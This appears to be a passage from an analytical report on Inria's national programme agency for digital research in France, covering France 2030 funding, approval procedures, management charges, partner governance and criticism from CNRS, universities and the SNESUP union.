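For the agencies' first new programmes, the State set aside €300 million from France 2030 in 2024. Six agencies submitted 22 outlines worth €643 million. On 19 July a committee of ministries under the research minister approved 12 in principle, held back five for further work and rejected five. The minister also told each agency to plan for €50–60 million, a near-equal split that the auditors would replace with amounts based on the proposals. By November the agencies had completed 15 full proposals and were asking for €355.1 million. Inria's agency had put forward six of the outlines, one of them jointly with CEA's components agency:

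| Proposal | Duration | July 2024 estimate | November 2024 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation, including safety | 4 years | €20 million | €20 million |
| Digital twins | 5 years | €20 million | €20 million |
| AI for science | 5 years | €20 million | €5 million |
| Components for AI (with CEA) | 6 years | €55 million | €40 million |
| Apollo | 2 years | €10 million | none |
| Integrated digital vision | 5 years | €10 million | none |

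One of the committee's reasons for rejecting outlines was that the work supported public policy, which would fit Apollo, rather than research. The State nevertheless allowed the agency to take over both Apollo and the high-risk research programme from Inria.

A proposal has to pass through six stages before any money arrives:

1. The ministers' research committee approves the outline.
2. Three outside experts from universities or industry review the full proposal separately. ANR suggests their names, which the research ministry, its security officer and SGPI must approve.
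3. Officials from the ministries concerned question the agency and give an opinion.
4. The executive committee of France 2030 decides on the funding.
5. The Prime Minister signs the decision if it exceeds €15 million, and SGPI signs smaller ones.
6. ANR agrees a contract with the agency and then releases the money.

The State was due to decide by the end of 2024. The executive committee met on 24 June 2025 and the research minister announced the result on 21 July, about seven months late. France had no stable government until February 2025, which explains part of the delay. But the auditors do not accept this excuse for the months that followed, because officials could have organised the reviews and hearings on their own. Inria's agency and CEA's components agency warned that in AI any delay could leave a proposal partly out of date.

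The auditors recommend that agencies organise the scientific review themselves and that a single committee give political approval. ANR would pay out a lump sum for each programme, and the agency would be accountable for how it is spent. SGPI defended the France 2030 committees, while the research ministry wanted to keep its own committee alongside them.

The 15 proposals reserve only €35.5 million for open calls, or 10% of the money requested. The agencies choose nearly all the other projects in advance, which is close to what Sportisse asked for in 2021. AI evaluation is one of only three programmes with open calls.

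Choosing projects directly should reduce administration, but the charges barely reflect this. The organisations may add 20% to a project's eligible costs for management, which makes management one sixth of the total. Governance, which includes meetings and events for the research community, can take about 5% more. The auditors estimate that management and governance together take 20–25% of the money, or roughly €60 million of the €300 million. Among the seven programmes with complete figures, Inria's AI evaluation programme had the lowest share, at 16.5%, while its digital twins programme was at 22.5%.

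These rates are not high by international standards. The EU's Horizon Europe programme allows 25%, and the American National Science Foundation pays 50% on average. But earlier French investment plans capped management charges at 4% and later 8%. The auditors mainly complain that organisations often charge the full 20%, however little administration a programme needs.

### One leader instead of three

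The French government has since used the agency model for a €25 million programme on sustainable digital technology, with money from France 2030. The programme, which Inria steers as programme agency, was not among the 15 proposals of 2024. Its researchers will study the environmental footprint of digital technology and how to measure and reduce it.

PEPR IA has almost three times as much money, but its three directors had to agree on everything. Under rules that the State and ANR agreed in August 2025, an agency programme needs only one contract with ANR, whereas earlier PEPRs need one for each project. ANR calculated that these rules would have cut the number of contracts for a €65 million PEPR on farming and digital technology from 20 to one, and the number of agreements passing money between institutions from 68 to 40.

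A single leader also makes it clearer who is responsible if a programme goes badly. But CEA and CNRS lose the direct say they have in PEPR IA and must rely more on the partners' committee, where other research bodies also sit. That could matter a good deal for sustainable digital technology, because the government lists pressure on raw materials and the growing number of devices among the problems, and hardware falls mainly to CEA's agency. The subject needs more than software expertise, though Inria may well be able to bring in the right teams.

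The agencies have also gained some responsibility for the older programmes. Under the mission letters, they were to provide "scientific supervision" of existing PEPRs. Inria and four other organisations thought this term was wrong because the State had not given them control. The August 2025 rules refer instead to coordination and coherence, and require the lead organisations to share their data with the agencies. Inria therefore remains one of three leaders of PEPR IA, while its agency also has to help coordinate that programme with others in the field.

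The agencies' longer-term funding is uncertain. When the auditors finished their work in autumn 2025, they found no money for further national programmes beyond the €300 million, apart from space research. France 2030 ends in 2027, and the research funding law for 2021–2030 set nothing aside for the agencies. The sustainable digital programme suggests that the State can still find modest sums within France 2030. The auditors want a lasting, multi-year budget for directed research, and warn that without one the agencies could fade as the alliances did. Inria is in a stronger position than most, with a contract that runs to 2028 and several large PEPRs under way. But it has by far the largest agency staff, and would probably have to pay for more of them itself if the programme money ran out.

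## How the agency shares decisions with other research bodies, and the objections

In his editorial for Inria's June 2025 annual report, Sportisse promised that the programme agency would work "for and with" the rest of digital research. He described a national community containing many local ones that place universities at the centre, and said that Inria's ambition should be their collective impact. The claim is modest, because he did not say that universities are also at the centre of the agency's decisions.

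### Seats on a committee, centres on campus

Other research bodies take part in the agency's decisions mainly through the partners' committee, which the Cour des comptes calls the agency's de facto board. Eleven of its 19 members are research organisations, including Inria itself, CEA, CNRS and Inserm. SGPI and ANR each have a seat.

Higher education has four seats on the committee. France Universités represents universities in general, Udice represents 13 large research universities and CDEFI represents engineering schools. The fourth seat belongs to the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools. No individual university is a member, whereas Inrae's agency for agriculture includes six. The auditors accept that relying on associations keeps a committee to a workable size, but they would like every agency to add a few universities that are strong in its field.

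The last two seats go to industry through sector committees, standing bodies where the State meets representatives of companies and their employees. One covers trusted digital products and the other covers the security industries. Each of the agency's programmes also has an advisory council that includes academics and people from industry. The auditors want companies to help design and pay for some programmes, because the agencies mostly only consult them now.

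The agency's other link with universities is the *Centre Inria de l'Université*. Inria began turning its regional centres into parts of their host universities in 2021, and the auditors count nine universities with such a centre. According to Jean-Yves Berthou, Inria's deputy head for relations with university sites, scientists at these centres can take part in running the university. At Paris-Saclay, Rennes and Grenoble Alpes, they can also become associate members of the teaching staff. In return, university researchers can use Inria's start-up programme. Berthou says universities also help set the agency's priorities through regular discussions with the centres and the agency.

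No other programme agency has a local network like this, and the auditors recommend it as a model. But only nine of France's roughly 70 universities have a centre, and the centre that links them to the agency is a branch of Inria. That should work well for a university whose digital research is already close to Inria's. It offers less to one whose computer scientists work mainly with CNRS or in the university's own laboratories. Across all fields, universities have 1,141 research units that they share with no other institution, and the auditors warn that the national organisations often cannot see what these units do.

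### Software for Inria, hardware for CEA

Inria's agency covers software and CEA's covers hardware. This division is clear enough for a chip or a programming language, but less so for cloud computing. Inria's agency has a programme on systems, networks and cloud, although the name of CEA's agency includes systems and infrastructure. Each organisation sits on the other's partners' committee.

Both agencies work on AI. Inria's agency is responsible for AI evaluation, and Inria also coordinates the research and higher education part of the national AI strategy. A model's speed and energy use depend heavily on the chip that runs it, so the two agencies jointly designed the programme on components for AI. It involves 27 laboratories with 50 parent institutions between them. The agencies have also written joint policy papers, including one on future digital infrastructure.

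Sharing AI between two digital agencies makes technical sense, but it means AI still lacks the single leader the agencies were supposed to provide. CNRS, the third leader of PEPR IA, runs neither agency but is a committee member in both.

### Setting priorities for competitors

Inria competes with CNRS, CEA and the universities for scientists, money and reputation, yet its chief executive also heads the agency that proposes programmes for all of them. The auditors contrast this with the American agencies, which mostly fund other people's research and so avoid this conflict of interest. DARPA, the defence research agency, has only about a hundred staff.

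The French government decided against creating a separate body with its own legal personality because it wanted no new structures and hoped to use the research organisations' knowledge of their fields. It also did not ask the organisations to strictly separate their two roles.

An institute's knowledge of its field can also lead it, in good faith, to overrate the subjects it is good at. Sportisse does not discuss this risk in his editorial.

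Members of parliament had raised this concern during the budget debates for 2024 and 2025, and it came up again when the finance committee discussed the audit on 19 November 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 042* (2025), the deputy Charles de Courson asked whether the agencies might become the *porte-flingue*, or hired guns, of the institutions that house them. Nacer Meddah, who heads the chamber of the Cour des comptes responsible for the audit, answered that they must not become their hosts' tools, and that if they merely protected their hosts' interests, one would have to ask what value they added. He wanted them to gradually gain some autonomy. Meddah had earlier named Inria as an example of a more directive approach, but he did not accuse it of favouring itself.

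The Cour des comptes suggests checking where the money goes. In 12 of the 15 programmes that the agencies proposed in 2024, 74% of the funding was to go to bodies other than the agencies' hosts. The health agency planned to pass on 89%. No breakdown was available for Inria's AI evaluation programme, and part of Inria's share of the digital twins programme might still go to partners. Joint laboratories make the figures harder to interpret, because money for a single laboratory benefits several institutions. The auditors want every proposal to include a breakdown and Hcéres to publish what each body actually received. They say the State should separate an agency further from its host, or even detach it completely, if it leaves its partners out.

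This is a fair test, but it requires several years of spending, so nobody could apply it to the programme closest to AI policy when the audit appeared.

### Why CNRS held back

CNRS made its reluctance public, and the auditors describe it as initially "reserved, if not hostile". It is the only national research organisation without a theme of its own and has a share in more than a third of all research units, so it feels responsible for every scientific community. Its institutes for earth and space sciences and for nuclear and particle physics had also been coordinating their fields nationally for years. CNRS told the auditors that it had hesitated because nobody had assessed the alliances and because the agencies' role and funding were unclear. It added that some of these questions were still open in 2025.

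Antoine Petit, then head of CNRS, had sounded much warmer when the Gillet report came out in June 2023. In CNRS's *Antoine Petit comments on the Gillet report*, he said the report "perfectly reflects" his discussions with Gillet's team. He welcomed the idea of research organisations coordinating national strategy, and expected CNRS to run an agency for climate, biodiversity and sustainable societies. But he stressed that running it would be a "complementary duty" and "by no means a change in our current duties".

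The two positions are compatible. Petit accepted an extra task in one field, not the transformation that Macron announced six months later. Sportisse also kept Inria's research going, so he and Petit differed less over substance than over how far their institutions should identify with the agency role. Inria could also embrace the role more easily because one agency could cover most of its work.

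The auditors find it understandable that CNRS then built only a small agency, since an organisation as large as CNRS would arouse distrust if it started giving orders.

### Participants or spectators?

France Universités told the auditors that it was satisfied with its part in the agencies, although it struggled with the number of meetings and the amount of information. Udice was more critical. It said that good relations often depended on earlier ties between an agency and a university, and that the pace of meetings could leave even large universities as spectators. It also said that agencies sometimes treated universities simply as a source of experts' names. Neither association was speaking specifically about Inria.

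The auditors' survey of partners' committees does single out Inria's agency. They asked members whether they felt properly involved in the agency's work:

| Agency and host | Replies | Yes | No | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital (Inria) | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Components (CEA) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Decarbonised energy (CEA) | 15 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Health (Inserm) | 22 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Space (CNES) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
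| Agriculture (Inrae) | 21 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Climate and biodiversity (CNRS) | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Inria's agency has the highest share of negative answers, at 29%, and the lowest share of positive ones. But these shares are based on very few answers. If one of the four dissatisfied partners had answered differently, Inria's agency would have been almost level with the energy agency.

Three of the 14 (21%) also said that the digital committee met too rarely, while eight found the number of meetings satisfactory. It had met three times in 2024, while four of the other committees had each met five times. But more meetings might not be enough, because the energy committee was one of those four and 20% of its members still wanted more.

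Some respondents went further and said that Inria's model could be *asphyxiant*, or suffocating, for digital research elsewhere. Inria rejected the word, pointing to its close cooperation with universities. It argued that strategic programmes let the State guarantee lasting resources to research teams, whoever employs them. It also complained that the auditors had not polled its 15 closest partner universities. For every agency, the auditors had questioned only committee members, so this did not put Inria at a particular disadvantage. They agreed with its point about lasting resources, but replied that this did not settle how well the partners cooperate. A team can receive steady funding from a programme without having had any influence on its subject.

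### Deciding and reassuring

The auditors say the agencies must balance making decisions with reassuring their partners. The State expects them to draw up a shared agenda and, where necessary, choose between competing options, without becoming other organisations' supervisors. For that they need their partners' trust, which the ministers' mission letters list among the criteria for success. Most agencies therefore spent their first year building trust and put off hard choices. Inria's agency, which was already running programmes, is able to make such choices but has more to do to reassure its partners.

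The auditors propose judging the agencies by their results, to get away from arguments about institutional power. The indicators would include the number of programmes and policy papers, the share of money going to other bodies, partners' satisfaction and how far industry is involved in running the programmes. The research ministry agreed. Inria's agency should do well on output but, judging by the survey, its weak point would be partners' satisfaction.

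The auditors also recommend consulting the partners' committee before appointing an executive director or programme directors, and sending it an annual financial report. These changes would take little effort and give partners some influence over who runs the agency.

### Criticism from Inria's own scientists

Inria's scientists had begun to object well before the agency existed. The Commission d'évaluation d'Inria warned about fashionable themes in *Eléments de réflexion sur la stratégie scientifique d'un institut de recherche*, which it approved on 30 September 2021. The commission also described how State programmes had begun to determine whom research teams could hire.

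After a change in its budget, Inria paid for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers only from contracts, including money from the State's large programmes, and from its foundation's income. Most of these posts were for subjects in the State's investment and recovery plans and needed a programme committee's approval. A quarter of the funding remained open to other subjects, but the commission expected that supervising the people hired with the rest would keep most of Inria's researchers busy. It welcomed Inria's decision to recruit more young researchers to permanent posts in return. But it wanted regular funding for project-teams, because those with few contracts would have little else to rely on.

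The commission also objected to the reasoning. In March 2021, the month Sportisse called the institute the State's armed wing, a note to Inria's board described Inria as "only an instrument in the service of the State". The commission quoted this note and replied that supporting public policy is only one of the institute's eight legal missions. The programme committee appears to have later become the agency's liaison committee with the ministries. If so, the objection applies to the agency as well.

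Inria's 2025 argument about lasting resources meets the commission's objection only in part, because it applies only to teams whose subject is in a programme. The commission had also reported that the number of researchers in networks and systems had fallen by 37% since 2009, a decline that may have begun long before Sportisse took over. In the 2024 annual report, Benoît Laroche de Roussane, Inria's head of administration, came close to conceding the commission's case on systems when he listed systems and microarchitecture among the long-neglected strategic fields in which Inria was investing again.

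### The union's objections

SNESUP, a union for university teachers and researchers, has opposed the agencies since they were first proposed. In *Financement de la recherche*, David and Minovez (2023) present the Gillet report as top-down planning. Minovez feared that universities would become mere local operators while national programmes set the priorities.

In September 2026, Le Snesup (2026), the union's magazine, complained that the agencies are run by appointed individuals with no link to elected scientific bodies. It also asked who distributes the money when there are no open calls. The partners' committee does not resolve the first complaint, because its members represent institutions rather than elected scientific bodies. As for the money, the approval procedure is public, but it lets the agencies choose most projects.

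Le Snesup also wrote that the executive directors got their jobs without the required public notice. This is doubtful for Inria. The auditors say its agency was the only one to publish a job description, in line with civil service rules, although they also list Inria among the bodies that broke those rules. The magazine's claim that the heads of the research organisations only pretended to hesitate does not fit CNRS's early hostility either.

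Open calls are an awkward subject for the union, because its 2023 dossier included an article by the chemist Bruno Chaudret arguing that the number of calls was sterilising research. At the finance committee's hearing, the deputy Pierre Henriet praised the agencies for reducing calls, which he said researchers strongly wanted. The union can consistently reject both open calls and the agencies' alternative, because it wants more regular funding and more power for elected scientists, so adding open calls to the agency's programmes would not be enough to satisfy it.

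Its most serious charge is that Inria announced it would recruit no doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or non-permanent engineers in 2025 (Le Snesup, 2025). The magazine said this was because all recruitment now served the creation of the agency, and it accused Inria of being willing not to train the next generation. It did not specify whether the halt covered posts funded by outside contracts. This omission is important because Inria had funded its non-permanent posts mainly through such contracts since 2021.

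That explanation looks too simple, because the agency's planned staff for 2025 equalled about 1.6% of Inria's workforce, too few to absorb all of Inria's recruitment. Laroche de Roussane's comments on the 2025 budget suggest another cause. He said that Inria had to heed calls for restraint in public spending and would make "the necessary efforts", while keeping to the strategy in its contract with the State. Saving money and protecting the agency could both have played a part. Whatever the cause, such a halt would most affect teams outside the State's programmes, the teams the evaluation commission had worried about four years earlier.
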